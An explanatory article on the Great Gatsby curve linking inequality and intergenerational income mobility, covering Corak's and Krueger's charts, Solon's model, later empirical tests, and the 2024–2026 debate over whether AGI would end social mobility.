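# The Great Gatsby curve and the claim that AGI will freeze social mobility

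## How the Great Gatsby curve was drawn, 2012–2013

The Great Gatsby curve is an upward-sloping line on a chart of countries, showing that children's earnings tend to follow their parents' earnings more closely where incomes are more unequal. Since late 2024 several writers have predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people now do for pay, would keep families in their present class positions. They expect the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital, to grow until a person's own work hardly matters. Capital here means productive things other than labour, such as machines, buildings and data centres, together with the wealth that buys them. The curve's relevance to that prediction is less obvious than it looks, because the curve comes from data on what fathers and sons earned by working.

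### Two kinds of mobility and one number

The Great Gatsby curve concerns relative mobility, which is how far a child's place in the income or wealth order differs from the parents' place. Absolute mobility is the share of children who end up with more real income than their parents had. "Getting ahead" can refer to either. If every family's income doubles in a generation and no family changes rank, absolute mobility is 100 per cent and relative mobility is zero.

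Its horizontal axis shows the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything). A Gini of 0.3 means that two people picked at random differ, on average, by 60 per cent of the mean income. The vertical axis shows the intergenerational elasticity, or IGE, which economists estimate with a regression:

ln(child's earnings) = α + β ln(father's earnings) + ε

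Here α represents whatever changed the earnings of the whole generation, such as productivity growth, and ε represents every influence on the child's earnings that is unrelated to the father's. The slope β is the IGE, the percentage difference in children's adult income associated with a one per cent difference in their parents' income. A higher IGE means less mobility. Most studies compare fathers and sons, because women's changing place in the labour market complicates the comparison, and most use earnings, which exclude dividends and rent.

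Because the equation is in logarithms, β works as an exponent. If a father earns twice the average, his son's expected earnings are 2 to the power β times the average, or about 15 per cent above average at β = 0.2 and 41 per cent above at β = 0.5. The Canadian economist Miles Corak, whose compilations supplied most of the data for the curve, uses a wider gap in *Do Poor Children Become Poor Adults?* (2006). He notes that in 1999 American households with children in the top fifth had twelve times as much money as those in the bottom fifth. With an IGE of 0.2, children from the richer homes could expect to earn 1.64 times as much as children from the poorer ones. With an IGE of 0.6, they could expect to earn 4.44 times as much. If the parents' gap had been sixfold, the children's gap at an IGE of 0.6 would have been less than threefold, so the same IGE leaves children further apart in a more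 unequal country.

The IGE equals the correlation between fathers' and sons' log earnings multiplied by the ratio of the sons' spread to the fathers' spread. It can therefore rise when pay becomes more unequal from one generation to the next, even if sons change places in the earnings ranking as much as before.

### From a question about Sweden to a White House chart

The idea of plotting inequality against mobility grew out of a comparison of Sweden and the United States. In *Intergenerational Income Mobility in Sweden Compared to the United States*, Björklund and Jäntti (1997) noted that the two countries were at opposite ends of the range of rich countries in disposable income inequality. Older studies had suggested that the correlation between American fathers' and sons' incomes was quite low, but recent studies with better data had put it at 0.4 to 0.5. Björklund and Jäntti asked whether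 Sweden might have more mobility as well as less inequality.

Answering that for more than two countries required comparable estimates, which were hard to produce. Corak found that published IGEs for the United States alone ranged from below 0.1 to above 0.6. Much of the range came from method. A single year's pay is a noisy measure of a father's lifetime earnings, and the noise lowers the estimated β. If the temporary swings have half the variance of lifetime earnings, a true IGE of 0.45 shows up as 0.30. The American estimates also varied with the fathers' age, averaging 0.43 for fathers under 45 and 0.15 for fathers 50 or older.

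Corak therefore adjusted most of the countries' figures to a common standard, roughly a father in his early forties with ten years of earnings. He used the French figure unadjusted, from the only study of France, because he lacked the information to scale it. The adjustment nearly doubled Denmark's figure. The only Danish estimate was 0.082, based on one year of pay for fathers aged about 50. Corak calculated that American data with the same two weaknesses would give 0.26, while better data would give 0.46, so he scaled the Danish number up in proportion, to 0.15. This assumes that earnings rise and fall with age in Denmark as they do in the United States. The adjustment is reasonable, and even a fairly large error in it would leave Denmark below the American figure of 0.47, but the Danish point on the chart depends partly on American data.

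The compilation covered nine countries. Corak set the IGEs beside the return to a university education, meaning the extra pre-tax pay that men got from a degree, as a yearly rate of return on its cost.

| Country | IGE, fathers and sons | Return to university education (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.15 | 7.9 |
| Norway | 0.17 | – |
| Finland | 0.18 | – |
| Canada | 0.19 | 8.4 |
| Sweden | 0.27 | 9.4 |
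| Germany | 0.32 | 7.1 |
| France | 0.41 | 13.3 |
| United States | 0.47 | 18.9 |
| United Kingdom | 0.50 | 18.1 |

The correlation was 0.88 across the seven countries with both figures. This first version of the curve had the return to schooling on its horizontal axis. According to Corak, Dan Andrews and Andrew Leigh in 2007 and Jo Blanden in 2011 were the first to put the Gini coefficient there instead.

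The chart reached the White House by email. In *How The Great Gatsby Curve got its name*, Corak (2016) recalls emailing Alan Krueger, the Princeton labour economist who then chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, about a New York Times article of 4 January 2012 on how hard Americans find it to rise from the bottom. He included a link to one of his blog posts in case Krueger ever needed a graph of inequality and mobility. On 9 January (the date given in Corak's 2025 lecture slides), Judd Cramer of Krueger's staff replied to ask about Corak's "IGEs", in an email that Corak nearly deleted as spam.

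Three days later Krueger spoke at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. In the speech, *The Rise and Consequences of Inequality in the United States* (2012), he plotted each country's IGE against its Gini coefficient for after-tax income in the mid-1980s, roughly when the children in the data were growing up. A critic in Brookings' *The Great Gatsby Curve* counts ten countries on the chart. Corak (2012) explained soon afterwards, in *Here is the source for the "Great Gatsby Curve"*, that some of the data came from a 2011 draft that covered a wider set of countries.

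Krueger wanted a name about the rich staying rich. Cramer told Corak that the junior staff each wrote down one suggestion, several playing on silver spoons and white picket fences. Cramer suggested the Great Gatsby curve, after the hero of F. Scott Fitzgerald's novel, who has trouble changing class despite his money. Krueger picked it and later gave Cramer and a colleague, Reid Stevens, a bottle of New Jersey wine for their help with the speech. Some academics joke that the name makes no sense, and it fits only loosely, since Gatsby's income rises a great deal.

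### Corak's thirteen countries

The version that most later work cites came the next year. Corak (2013), in *Income Inequality, Equality of Opportunity, and Intergenerational Mobility*, plotted thirteen rich countries. The horizontal axis showed the Gini coefficient of disposable household income in about 1985, and the vertical axis showed the IGE for sons born in the early to mid 1960s, using their adult earnings from the mid to late 1990s. Denmark, Norway and Finland were at the bottom left, with low inequality and IGEs below 0.2. The United States, the United Kingdom and Italy were towards the top right, with IGEs of about 0.5. Corak used the adjustments from his earlier compilation, updated with newer studies. He presented the estimates as the right ones for comparing countries, though not necessarily the best available for any one country. Many poorer countries, which he left off this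 chart, have even higher IGEs.

A single slope for each country doesn't show where in the earnings distribution sons are most likely to stay near their fathers' position. To find out, Corak compared the United States with Canada, a neighbour with similar data and an IGE about half as large. The two countries hardly differ across the broad middle, where a father's position is a poor guide to his son's. They differ at the ends. More than half of American sons whose fathers were in the top tenth of earners stayed in the top three tenths, and about half of those whose fathers were in the bottom tenth stayed in the bottom three tenths. In Canada, fewer sons stayed at the top, and many more of those who started at the bottom reached the upper half.

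Even in mobile countries, the sons of top earners tend to stay near the top. Corak cites research on Denmark, Finland and Norway which found that having a high-earning father was a clear advantage to a son, although having a low-earning father was no disadvantage. In Canada, almost seven in ten sons of fathers in the top 1 per cent had at some point worked for an employer that had also employed their father, compared with about four in ten of all sons. Corak suggests that Canada and Sweden combine high mobility for most people with something like a dynasty in the top 1 per cent. Because the IGE is an average, it can be low even in a country where many of the people most likely to own capital inherited their position.

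### Schooling as the mechanism

Corak wrote that the curve "is not a causal relationship", but he thought dismissing it for that reason was too glib. (Economists have since tested whether inequality itself lowers mobility, with mixed results.) The mechanism he had in mind was parents' investment in human capital, meaning the skills, education and health that raise what a person can earn. Richer parents can buy more of it for their children, and they have more reason to where skilled work is highly paid. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2000s, American families in the top fifth raised their yearly spending on books, child care, summer camps, private schooling and the like from $3,500 to almost $9,000 per child. Families in the bottom fifth raised theirs from about $835 to just over $1,300.

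The formal version belongs to Gary Solon, an American economist who built on earlier models by Gary Becker and Nigel Tomes. Solon, in *A Model of Intergenerational Mobility Variation over Time and Place*, a chapter published in 2004, imagines a family with one parent and one child. The parent divides after-tax earnings between consumption and investment in the child's human capital, caring about both. Four things then settle how closely the child's income follows the parent's:

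- p, the earnings return to human capital: how much more the labour market pays for more of it.
- θ, the effect of investment on human capital: how much skill or health a given outlay produces.
- γ, the progressivity of public spending: how strongly government investment in children, relative to their parents' income, favours poorer families.
- λ, the inheritance of endowments: how far traits and advantages that nobody in the model chooses to buy, from genes to family connections, pass from parent to child.

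Since richer parents invest more, a parent's income feeds into the child's with a strength of (1−γ)θp. That alone would be the IGE if endowments did not run in families. But they do, and a parent with a lucky endowment tends to have both a high income and a well-endowed child, which adds to the measured link. When the economy has settled into a steady state the two channels combine as

β = [(1−γ)θp + λ] / [1 + (1−γ)θpλ]

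If λ is 0.2 and (1−γ)θp is 0.3, the IGE is 0.5/1.06, or 0.47. If (1−γ)θp rises to 0.4, either because skill pays better or because public spending has become less progressive, the IGE rises to 0.6/1.08, or 0.56.

In the same model, income inequality also rises with p, θ and λ and falls with γ. Countries that differ in any of these will therefore tend to line up along an upward slope, which is the Great Gatsby curve. Another factor, such as a high return to skill, both raises inequality and lowers mobility; inequality itself does not lower mobility in this model. The fit need not be exact, because the amount of pure luck in children's endowments affects inequality but does not enter the formula for β.

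Solon also worked out how the IGE moves from one steady state to another. If the return to human capital rises from p to p′, the IGE for the first generation affected is the old IGE multiplied by p′/p. In the example, if the whole change came from a one-third rise in the return, the IGE would jump to 0.63 before settling at 0.56. The jump comes from the quirk described earlier. The sons' earnings are more spread out than their fathers' were, but the correlation between the two is unchanged, so a measure based on ranks would show no loss of mobility in that generation.

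American history offers some support for the model. Corak reports that the return to college rose from 9 per cent in 1980 to about 13 per cent two decades later, while the father–son IGE rose from 0.38 to about 0.55. Solon's rule for the first generation gives 0.38 × 13/9, or 0.55, which matches Corak's figure. But this is only one country and one pair of dates, and Corak cites in a footnote two other studies that found no statistically significant change in the American IGE since the war. He also finds that across countries a higher premium for graduates goes with lower mobility, with Italy as the clearest exception.

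The mechanism leaves out inherited financial wealth, and this omission matters as much for the argument about AGI as what the mechanism includes. Solon assumes, for simplicity, that parents leave their children no financial assets. Corak expected the top 1 per cent to turn their earnings into capital and pass on more wealth, but he called this "a topic not addressed at all in this paper". In both works, children become rich through skills that employers pay for, or at least through being hired.

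### Krueger's forecast

In his 2012 speech, Krueger used the curve to project the IGE for the next generation of Americans. US inequality had risen sharply since the 1980s, so he moved the United States along the line through the countries to its new level of inequality and read off the corresponding IGE. It rose from 0.47 to 0.56, which he described as an increase of about a quarter, though on those figures it is closer to a fifth.

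The method uses differences between countries at one time to predict changes within one country over time. Krueger called the forecast rough and conceded in a footnote that the relationship might not hold, for example because the chart omits other variables. He thought it probably would, since richer families can buy their children more education and the reward for education had grown. In a later defence, *The great utility of the Great Gatsby Curve*, he relied on Solon's model for the theory and added that wealthy parents can get their children into job networks and the right summer internships. Fourteen years after the speech, the predicted fall in mobility had not clearly happened. Battiston, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *The Short and Long Run Dynamics of the Great Gatsby Curve*, judge that the existing evidence points to small decreases at most.

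Krueger's two figures, 0.47 and 0.56, match those in the worked example of Solon's formula by coincidence. He got his from a line through a scatter plot of countries and did not assign values to p, θ, γ or λ.

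## Does inequality cause low mobility? Tests since 2013

Krueger's forecast assumed that inequality lowers mobility. The influence can also run from low mobility to inequality, and some of that is arithmetic. Suppose the regression behind the IGE holds for one generation after another with the same β. The variance of the children's log incomes is then β² times the variance of their parents' log incomes, plus the variance of ε, the part unrelated to the parents. After enough generations, the variance settles at

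var(log income) = var(ε) / (1 − β²)

With a higher β, more of each generation's inequality carries over to the next, and the next generation's own good and bad luck adds to it. Moving β from 0.2 to 0.5, roughly the distance from the Nordic countries to the United States, raises the long-run variance by 28 per cent. Three quarters of the increase comes in the first generation. If incomes follow the usual log-normal distribution, a Gini of 0.25 would rise to about 0.28.

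In this model, β does not depend on inequality, so it stays the same if some outside event spreads parents' incomes further apart. Durlauf and Seshadri (2017) point out in *Understanding the Great Gatsby Curve* that the linear model can produce the curve, but only with low mobility as the cause and inequality as the effect. Jackson (2024) swaps the chart's axes in *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* for much the same reason.

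In *On the Link Between Intergenerational Mobility and Inequality* (2019), the economist Yonatan Berman estimated that this arithmetic accounts for at least 64 per cent of the variation in mobility across 36 countries. Most of the curve could therefore exist without inequality having any effect on mobility. But the estimate doesn't rule out such an effect, because a formula linking the two would fit equally well whichever changed first.

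In their review *The Great Gatsby Curve*, Durlauf, Kourtellos and Tan (2022) accept the arithmetic but argue that the curve still needs a social explanation. In some models, inequality and persistence (low mobility) need not rise together, so the data could have shown no curve. The differences in β between countries also need explaining. They group the explanations into five classes: what parents spend on their children, how children acquire skills at home, the influence of neighbourhoods and schools, the politics of taxes and public education, and what children aspire to.

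In all of these theories, inequality can reduce mobility only if the relationship between parents' and children's incomes is not a single fixed straight line. Suppose poor parents cannot borrow to pay for college, while richer parents already buy all the schooling their children can use. Extra income then makes a large difference to poor children and little to richer ones. The measured IGE, which is the slope of a single line drawn through both groups, would rise if inequality pushed more families into the poor group, but would barely change if inequality grew because the richest got richer. Studies looking for such bends in the relationship have had mixed results, which Durlauf, Kourtellos and Tan attribute partly to weak tests.

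### Comparing places

The cross-country pattern also appears in a much larger sample. In *Intergenerational Income Mobility around the World*, Muñoz Saavedra and Van der Weide (2025) assembled estimates for 87 countries with 84 per cent of the world's population, and found that more unequal countries tend to be less mobile. Their elasticities cover only fathers and sons, according to the World Bank's *What is the Global Database on Intergenerational Mobility (GDIM)*. They also found more mobility in richer countries, so national income could explain part of the pattern, as could many other things.

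Critics had suspected that the original chart depended on its choice of data. Winship and Schneider preferred inequality data from the Luxembourg Income Study. They also raised the use of rank correlations, which compare parents' and children's places in the income order, instead of the IGE. Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank, replied in *A response to another attack on the Great Gatsby curve* that the critics' preferred inequality data made the line steeper and the fit closer. It called the point about ranks more nuanced. The objection about ranks is the stronger of the two, because the IGE also reflects the spread of incomes.

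Comparisons within one country help with both problems, because they hold national institutions roughly constant and researchers can often use ranks. Durlauf, Kourtellos and Tan list studies that found a curve across regions of Canada, China, Italy, South Korea, Sweden and the United States, and one that found none in France or Spain. In China, the relationship became much weaker when the researchers compared changes within provinces instead of levels, which suggests that lasting differences between provinces accounted for a good part of it.

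Mobility varies widely within the United States. In *Is the United States Still a Land of Opportunity?*, Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2014) report that a child from the poorest fifth of families had a 4 per cent chance of reaching the richest fifth in parts of the Southeast, and over 12 per cent in other regions, such as the Mountain states. Local labour markets with higher inequality tend to have lower mobility, whether researchers measure it by ranks or by how far poor children rise.

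However, the relationship reverses among the most mobile places. *Mobile but Miserable* (Allmis, Elliott and colleagues, September 2026) compared about 3,100 US counties. It measured mobility by the average national income rank reached by children whose parents were at the 25th percentile. In its regressions, county inequality falls as this rank rises to about the 50th to 54th percentile, then increases. The average rank outside one oil region is about the 43rd percentile, so most counties are in the range where higher mobility goes with lower inequality.

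Allmis and colleagues explain the reversal with a model in which earnings depend on family background and ability. When background determines nearly all of a person's earnings, giving ability more weight lifts talented poor children and narrows the gaps. Once talented poor children already earn more than less able rich ones, giving ability still more weight widens the gaps. The explanation is plausible, but an economic boom can also raise mobility and inequality together without changing how much background matters. In the oil counties around the Bakken formation in North Dakota and Montana, which were among the most mobile, the average rank was about the 59th percentile after a drilling boom that enriched oil workers and landowners and left many renters worse off.

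The relationship between inequality and mobility can also reverse, depending on how mobility is measured. In *The Great Gatsby Curve: Upward Mobility, Persistence and Inequality*, Genicot, Mayoral and Ray used measures that count a society as upwardly mobile when poorer people's incomes grow faster than richer people's. Across several countries and periods, these measures were higher where inequality was initially higher.

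### Comparing generations

Krueger's forecast was about change over time, and the most direct evidence on that comes from American tax records. Chetty and colleagues studied people born between 1971 and 1993. They ranked children by family income at age 29 or 30 against others born in the same year, ranked the parents by income too, and estimated how much a child's rank rose with the parents' rank. A slope of 0.30 means that children from the richest families rank, on average, about 30 percentiles above children from the poorest.

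The slope was 0.299 for people born in 1971–1974, 0.291 for 1975–1978 and 0.313 for 1979–1982. For younger people, Chetty and colleagues used income at 26 or college attendance at 19, scaled to match. The combined series was flat. A child from the poorest fifth had an 8.4 per cent chance of reaching the richest fifth if born in 1971, and a 9 per cent chance if born in 1986. Inequality rose among both the parents and the children, so a given difference in rank became worth more money even though the odds of changing rank stayed the same. The IGE was also flat, because the two generations' incomes spread out at similar rates.

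Mobility may already have fallen before these people were born. In *The Decline in Intergenerational Mobility after 1980*, Davis and Mazumder (2026) compared Americans born around 1950 with those born around 1960, who entered the labour market after inequality began to rise. The rank slope rose from 0.25 to 0.36 and the IGE from 0.28 to 0.45, with larger increases for men. An earlier version of the paper used two national surveys, with groups born in 1948–1953 and 1961–1964. Davis and Mazumder attribute part of the change to higher returns to schooling. Another part came from marriage, which became more closely tied to parents' income and adds a second earner to many households.

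In a 2019 draft of this work, Berman calculated that arithmetic could account for over 90 per cent of the change in the American IGE. The rise in the rank slope is harder to dismiss as arithmetic, since ranks do not depend on how far apart incomes are. But this is one before-and-after comparison, and much else changed in the American economy around 1980. Lee and Solon, in a 2009 study that Chetty and colleagues cite, found no significant change in the IGE between people born in 1950 and in 1970.

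If Davis and Mazumder are right, American mobility dropped once and then stayed level while inequality kept rising. One explanation, which Durlauf, Kourtellos and Tan attribute to Chetty and three co-authors, is that much of the later increase in inequality came from very large gains at the very top. Those families could already pay for their children's education, so making them richer had little effect on where their children ranked in the income distribution. This fits the theory that borrowing limits affect mobility, although Durlauf, Kourtellos and Tan would like to see the explanation tested formally.

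Other countries have seen inequality and persistence rise together. *Rising Inequality, Declining Mobility* (Baarck, Bode and Peichl, 2025) studied Germans born between 1968 and 1987. Persistence rose sharply for those born in the late 1970s and early 1980s, around the time of a surge in income inequality, and then levelled off. Parents' income also came to matter more for children's education. *Temporal and Regional Variation in Intergenerational Income Mobility in New Zealand* found that people who grew up in more unequal regions or periods were less mobile, but says that this does not imply causality.

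Another possibility is that the effect takes longer than a generation to appear. Battiston and colleagues linked fathers and sons across American censuses from 1880 to 1940 and added modern tax data. Early censuses did not record income, so the researchers estimated it from occupation, age, race and state. In every period studied, counties with more inequality had less mobility, including by rank-based measures.

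Between 1900 and 1920, a rise in a county's inequality had no clear relationship with its mobility. Between 1920 and 1940, mobility tended to rise slightly where inequality had risen more. Rising inequality went with falling mobility only over periods of 70 to 90 years, and the relationship was weak. A county that moved up ten percentile places in the ranking by inequality moved down a little over one place in the ranking by mobility.

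Battiston and colleagues conclude that the recent rise in American inequality may still lower mobility if it lasts. Their long-run result gives limited support for that warning, because it concerns counties' relative positions, which would not shift if a change affected every county equally. Many things besides inequality also changed in these counties over 90 years.

Krueger's forecast that the IGE would rise by about a fifth has not come true so far. Chetty and colleagues' margin of error allows a rise of at most about 6 per cent in the rank slope across everyone born from 1971 to 1993. The rank slope and the IGE are different measures, but the IGE was also flat for the people old enough to measure. The forecast cannot be fully tested yet because it was about the next generation. A child who was ten when Krueger spoke is now about 24, too young for a reliable estimate of lifetime earnings.

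### Neighbourhoods, schools and taxes

Researchers have also tested how inequality might affect children. Durlauf and Seshadri propose that it does so through segregation. Parents prefer affluent neighbours, whose taxes pay for better schools and whose children make better-connected classmates. When incomes become more unequal, rich families have more reason to live separately, and the neighbourhoods they leave become poorer. Children's skills then diverge, even if their own parents do nothing differently.

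The separate steps have good support. In Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered poor families help to move to less poor neighbourhoods, children who moved when young did substantially better as adults, while those who moved as adolescents did worse. Researchers who studied court-ordered changes in school funding found that 10 per cent more spending per pupil raised the pupils' later wages by about 7 per cent.

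The evidence that inequality itself affects mobility is weaker. Durlauf and Seshadri call their direct evidence of a curve over time in the United States "modest". A neighbourhood's average income helped to predict how its children did, but Durlauf, Kourtellos and Tan note that the spread of incomes there made little difference. In a 2015 study, Bloome likewise found that inequality in the state, county or local labour market where Americans grew up had little bearing on their mobility. Durlauf, Kourtellos and Tan say such results may challenge the neighbourhood theories, though they also think the statistical models may have been too crude to detect traps at the bottom or the top.

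As in Solon's model, a third factor may affect both inequality and mobility. A 2015 model by Halter, which the same review describes, included parents' spending on education, government spending and taxes. Giving the United States Denmark's tax system lowered the American IGE from 0.47 to about 0.30, closing about half the gap with Denmark. In this model, progressive taxes increase mobility because they fund public education, which replaces some of what rich parents would otherwise buy. Since such taxes also reduce inequality in disposable income, they could produce a Great Gatsby curve by themselves.

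Evidence on race in the United States supports the same conclusion. Jácome, Kuziemko and Naidu (2024) found that American mobility rose between people born in the 1910s and those born in the 1940s, and that narrowing income gaps between Black and white Americans accounted for about half of the rise. Closing those gaps both reduces inequality and weakens the link between people's incomes and the families they were born into.

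Inequality probably reduces mobility in some circumstances, especially where it leaves more parents unable to pay for things their children need. The evidence does not support predicting a country's future mobility from its Gini coefficient, as Krueger did.

### Inherited wealth

Almost all of this evidence is about income. Chetty and colleagues include investment income, but they measure children's income at about 30, when most people's parents are still alive, so a fortune inherited at 55 does not appear in their figures.

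The causes may differ too. Jackson separates the forces that concentrate wealth, such as high returns to capital and monopoly profits, from forces such as borrowing limits and discrimination, which do more to explain unequal schooling, jobs and wages. A policy that addresses the second group, such as better schools, may do little about the first.

Rich parents can pass on skills, habits and useful acquaintances as well as money, so money may not be the reason their children are rich. To tell these causes apart, researchers need cases in which one changes without the others. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) studied the sons and grandsons of American slaveholders who lost fortunes in the Civil War but could keep their skills and connections. If the descendants regained their old position rather than falling for good, that would be evidence that money was not essential.

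Fagereng, Mogstad and Rønning (2021) studied Korean adoptees in Norway. If adoptees' wealth resembles that of the parents who raised them, the cause could be upbringing, connections or gifts of money, but not genes. Nekoei and Seim (2023) studied inheritances in Sweden, which transfer money directly. That money can maintain a family's position only as long as the heirs keep it.

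## The 2024 essay claiming AGI would end social mobility, and the replies

On 28 December 2024 Rudolf Laine, a writer on AI who publishes as L Rudolf L, posted an essay arguing that after AGI hardly anybody could overtake people who inherit fortunes. Heirs can lose their place even if they keep their fortunes, provided enough other people grow richer. People born without money have risen by working, founding companies or winning power, and Laine expected machines to close nearly all of those routes.

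The essay does not mention the Great Gatsby curve or include any data on parents and children. The usual theory behind the curve depends on employers rewarding skills, and Laine assumes a world where they no longer do.

### From wages to ownership

Laine assumes that AI can do the vast majority of paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people, so that human effort has almost no market value. Laine thinks money would still matter, because even a vast output is finite and there will be prices as long as many people and companies trade with each other. Some people who make the same assumption expect money to stop mattering, either because governments would pay everyone a universal basic income (a regular payment without conditions) or because superintelligent machines would make everything plentiful.

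The essay also argues that money currently buys factories more easily than outstanding people. Laine's main example is Blue Origin, the rocket company Jeff Bezos started in 2000, two years before SpaceX. Bezos had $4.7 billion at the time, and Blue Origin now employs almost as many people as SpaceX (11,000 against 13,000), yet SpaceX has been far more successful. Laine argues that talent is rare and that investors who lack a skill are poor judges of it in others. The most talented people also tend to care more about their own projects than a salary. In Laine's view, AI would remove these obstacles. Once one AI researcher had made a breakthrough, anyone who could pay for the chips could run copies of the AI and set them to work on anything.

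The SpaceX example is weaker than the argument it supports. One reader objected that SpaceX, with its investors, contracts and sales, has never had less money than Blue Origin. If so, the example doesn't show talent beating money. Laine's other example, the Wright brothers, is clearer. They had the resources of a bicycle shop and beat the well-funded Samuel Langley into the air.

Most people would lose the leverage that comes from being needed. Laine argues that since the industrial revolution, states have had selfish reasons to educate their people and leave them fairly free, because skilled workers and prosperous customers made a country strong. Governments also had to worry about strikes and mutinies. If AI ran the economy and the army, a state that spent heavily on people could fall behind one that spent the money on machines. A basic income would then depend on the goodwill of whoever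 held power. Laine considers democracy the best protection, but only about 13 per cent of the world's people live in a liberal democracy.

The essay reviews the ways outsiders have risen and argues that most are closing. Investors could fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups without looking for founders. Human thinkers would have to compete with a great many ideas from machines. Military adventurers lost the ability to seize great power long ago, because a modern army needs a large industrial base. Politics would be the least affected route, since most people probably want human politicians and politicians make the rules. Laine also concedes that the AI of 2024 was making it easier to start a company.

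Laine forecast that the era of human achievement in the hard sciences would probably end "within a few years", because AI improves fast wherever success is easy to check. Two years later, mathematics has moved far in that direction. AI systems have solved some of its famous open problems, although human researchers still contribute.

These results make Laine's assumption about AI's abilities more believable. They are weaker evidence about class, because proving theorems is rarely how people become rich. The jobs that matter for social mobility are mostly ordinary ones, and success in many of them is much harder to check than a proof.

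### The missing levellers

Governments could in principle share out the capital, but Laine doubts that they will, relying on *The Great Leveler* (2017) by the historian Walter Scheidel. Scheidel argues that large falls in inequality have come from mass warfare, violent revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from peaceful politics. Laine adds that countries racing to build AI would be courting the owners of capital.

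Scheidel's history may be even less encouraging than Laine suggests. Plague reduced inequality largely by making workers scarce, so landlords had to pay the survivors more. Mass warfare made governments depend on millions of soldiers and factory workers, which helped justify heavy taxes on the rich. After full automation, when machines can do every task in production, neither plague nor war would raise the value of ordinary people. Revolution and state collapse could still strip owners of their property.

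But Scheidel writes about how unequal societies are, and a society can stay equally unequal for a century while the families at the top change. The absence of a great levelling would not by itself end social mobility. To conclude that mobility would end, Laine needs the earlier claim that people without capital can no longer get any.

If all the steps hold, the best outcome Laine can see is a society like Norway but richer, more unequal and completely static, with AI in place of oil. Everyone would live well, but people would owe their importance to what they or a relative did before AGI, such as an uncle's job at OpenAI, and children would grow up "with social mobility extinct". In a worse case, AI trillionaires would become a permanent aristocracy with almost unchecked power. In the worst case, humanity would die out because the pursuit of money and power no longer required people.

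Many readers responded by debating whether to save money before AGI or how bad inequality between people would be. Laine later called these side issues and said the main point was that powerful institutions would have less reason to care about people, rich or poor. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Laine, made that point central and treated the end of mobility as one consequence of a broader loss of power. The series included a revised version of the original essay. It compared AI with the oil wealth that allows some governments to neglect their citizens, and it proposed remedies, including AI tools that make workers more useful instead of replacing them.

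### Could newcomers still win?

One early critic objected that rich companies often lose to poorer ones. The critic's example was Google, which invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models), built its own chips and data centres, had more cash than almost anyone, and still fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Laine had already addressed this in the essay, arguing that newcomers win by recruiting people whom money alone can't attract, and that AGI would end that advantage.

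Human researchers were still choosing where to work in the Google example, so it doesn't show what would happen in the world Laine describes. OpenAI and Anthropic also raised enormous sums, and by late 2026 Google's models were again among the strongest. But established companies also fail because they protect their old products or because their managers misjudge a new market. The essay gives little reason to think that buying better labour would prevent these failures, and if it didn't, some owners would keep losing to others.

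A similar objection is that when labour is cheap for everyone, profits move to whoever controls the next scarce thing, such as chip factories, electricity or rare earth minerals. Nvidia, which sells the chips, had become worth more than any company competing directly to build the best AI. The reply at the time was that chip factories and power stations are capital. That is true, and it supports the claim that capital would matter more than labour, but it doesn't show that the same people would stay rich. An ice cream van and a rare earth refinery are both capital, and a change that enriches the owner of one could ruin the owner of the other.

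The Chinese essay *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* ("A frightening idea is going round Silicon Valley"; Gelong, 2026) takes this furthest. Gelong notes that in 1873 some 7,000 gentry and noble families held about 80 per cent of the land in the British Isles, and that their dominance did not survive industrial warfare. Gelong argues that today's elites depend on control of information, distribution and large organisations, all of which AI undermines. Chegg, an American company that sold homework help, has lost more than 99.5 per cent of its peak market value.

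Chegg's shareholders certainly moved down. But the comparison with the aristocracy is awkward, because the nobles lost their place when factories and armies needed huge numbers of ordinary people, and Laine assumes that this need has gone. Both objections give reason to expect turnover among owners, which makes a completely frozen order less likely, but neither shows how somebody who owns nothing could become an owner.

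### Would the owners be safe?

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Fernando Borretti accepts the assumption that AI does everything and argues that owning shares in an AI company would protect nobody, because shares have value only while a state enforces property rights. A government that seizes companies today harms itself, because the people who run and work in them lose their reason to try, but obedient machines would keep working. In a serious war the government would take what it needed, and the owners, who by then would neither fight nor produce anything, could not prevent it. Officials would soon lose control too, because states that left decisions to faster machines would defeat those that waited for humans.

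Borretti thinks the crux is how much political power rich people have, and that they have much less than others suppose. This is hard to judge in advance. Laine expects the top AI companies to be as powerful as states. If a government's army ran on a company's systems, the government might find it difficult to arrest the company's owners. Borretti replies that states don't let companies own fighter jets and won't let them have autonomous weapons either. That rule might be difficult to enforce if only a company's engineers could check what its systems were doing.

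Roman history shows that people at the bottom of a society can stay stuck there while the ruling class changes. In the late empire, large landowners absorbed many small farms, emperors made occupations hereditary, and the law tied many tenants to the land. The senatorial families who gained from this did not last as a ruling class. By the eighth century, soldiers and churchmen held power across most of the former western empire, but the tenants' descendants were still tied to the land. If this happened again, the advice to get rich before AGI would be wrong, but the people Laine expects to be stuck would be no better off.

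Workers have escaped what looked like a permanent underclass before. Within about a century, nineteenth-century factory workers won better conditions and political rights through unions and strikes, and in some countries they joined revolutions. But a strike hurts only employers who need the strikers, so strikes would lose their force if AGI could do the same work.

Voting power doesn't depend on economic usefulness in the same way. Retired people produce little for the market and cannot strike, yet democracies pay them large pensions. This counts against the idea that states look after only the people they need. But pensioners have an advantage that a jobless majority would lack, because the workers who pay for their pensions expect to retire one day.

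Political organising has also begun while most people still have jobs. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, the journalist Jasmine Sun told the academic Rory Truex that on visits to Washington in early 2026 she had noticed unions, social conservatives and campaigners against corporate power working out how to oppose AI. Few of them, she said, had paid much attention to it before. Laine would welcome this, having urged people to secure the goodwill of the powerful while they still had leverage. Nobody can test yet whether any resulting laws would outlast that leverage.

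### A moon for everyone

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (January 2026) that even if a few people ended up owning everything, the others might be comfortable. He thinks that most futures with superintelligence end in either extinction or plenty for all, and that oligarchs capture the gains in only a narrow range of cases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, and Alexander jokes that in an economy spanning galaxies, the worst that could happen to you is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

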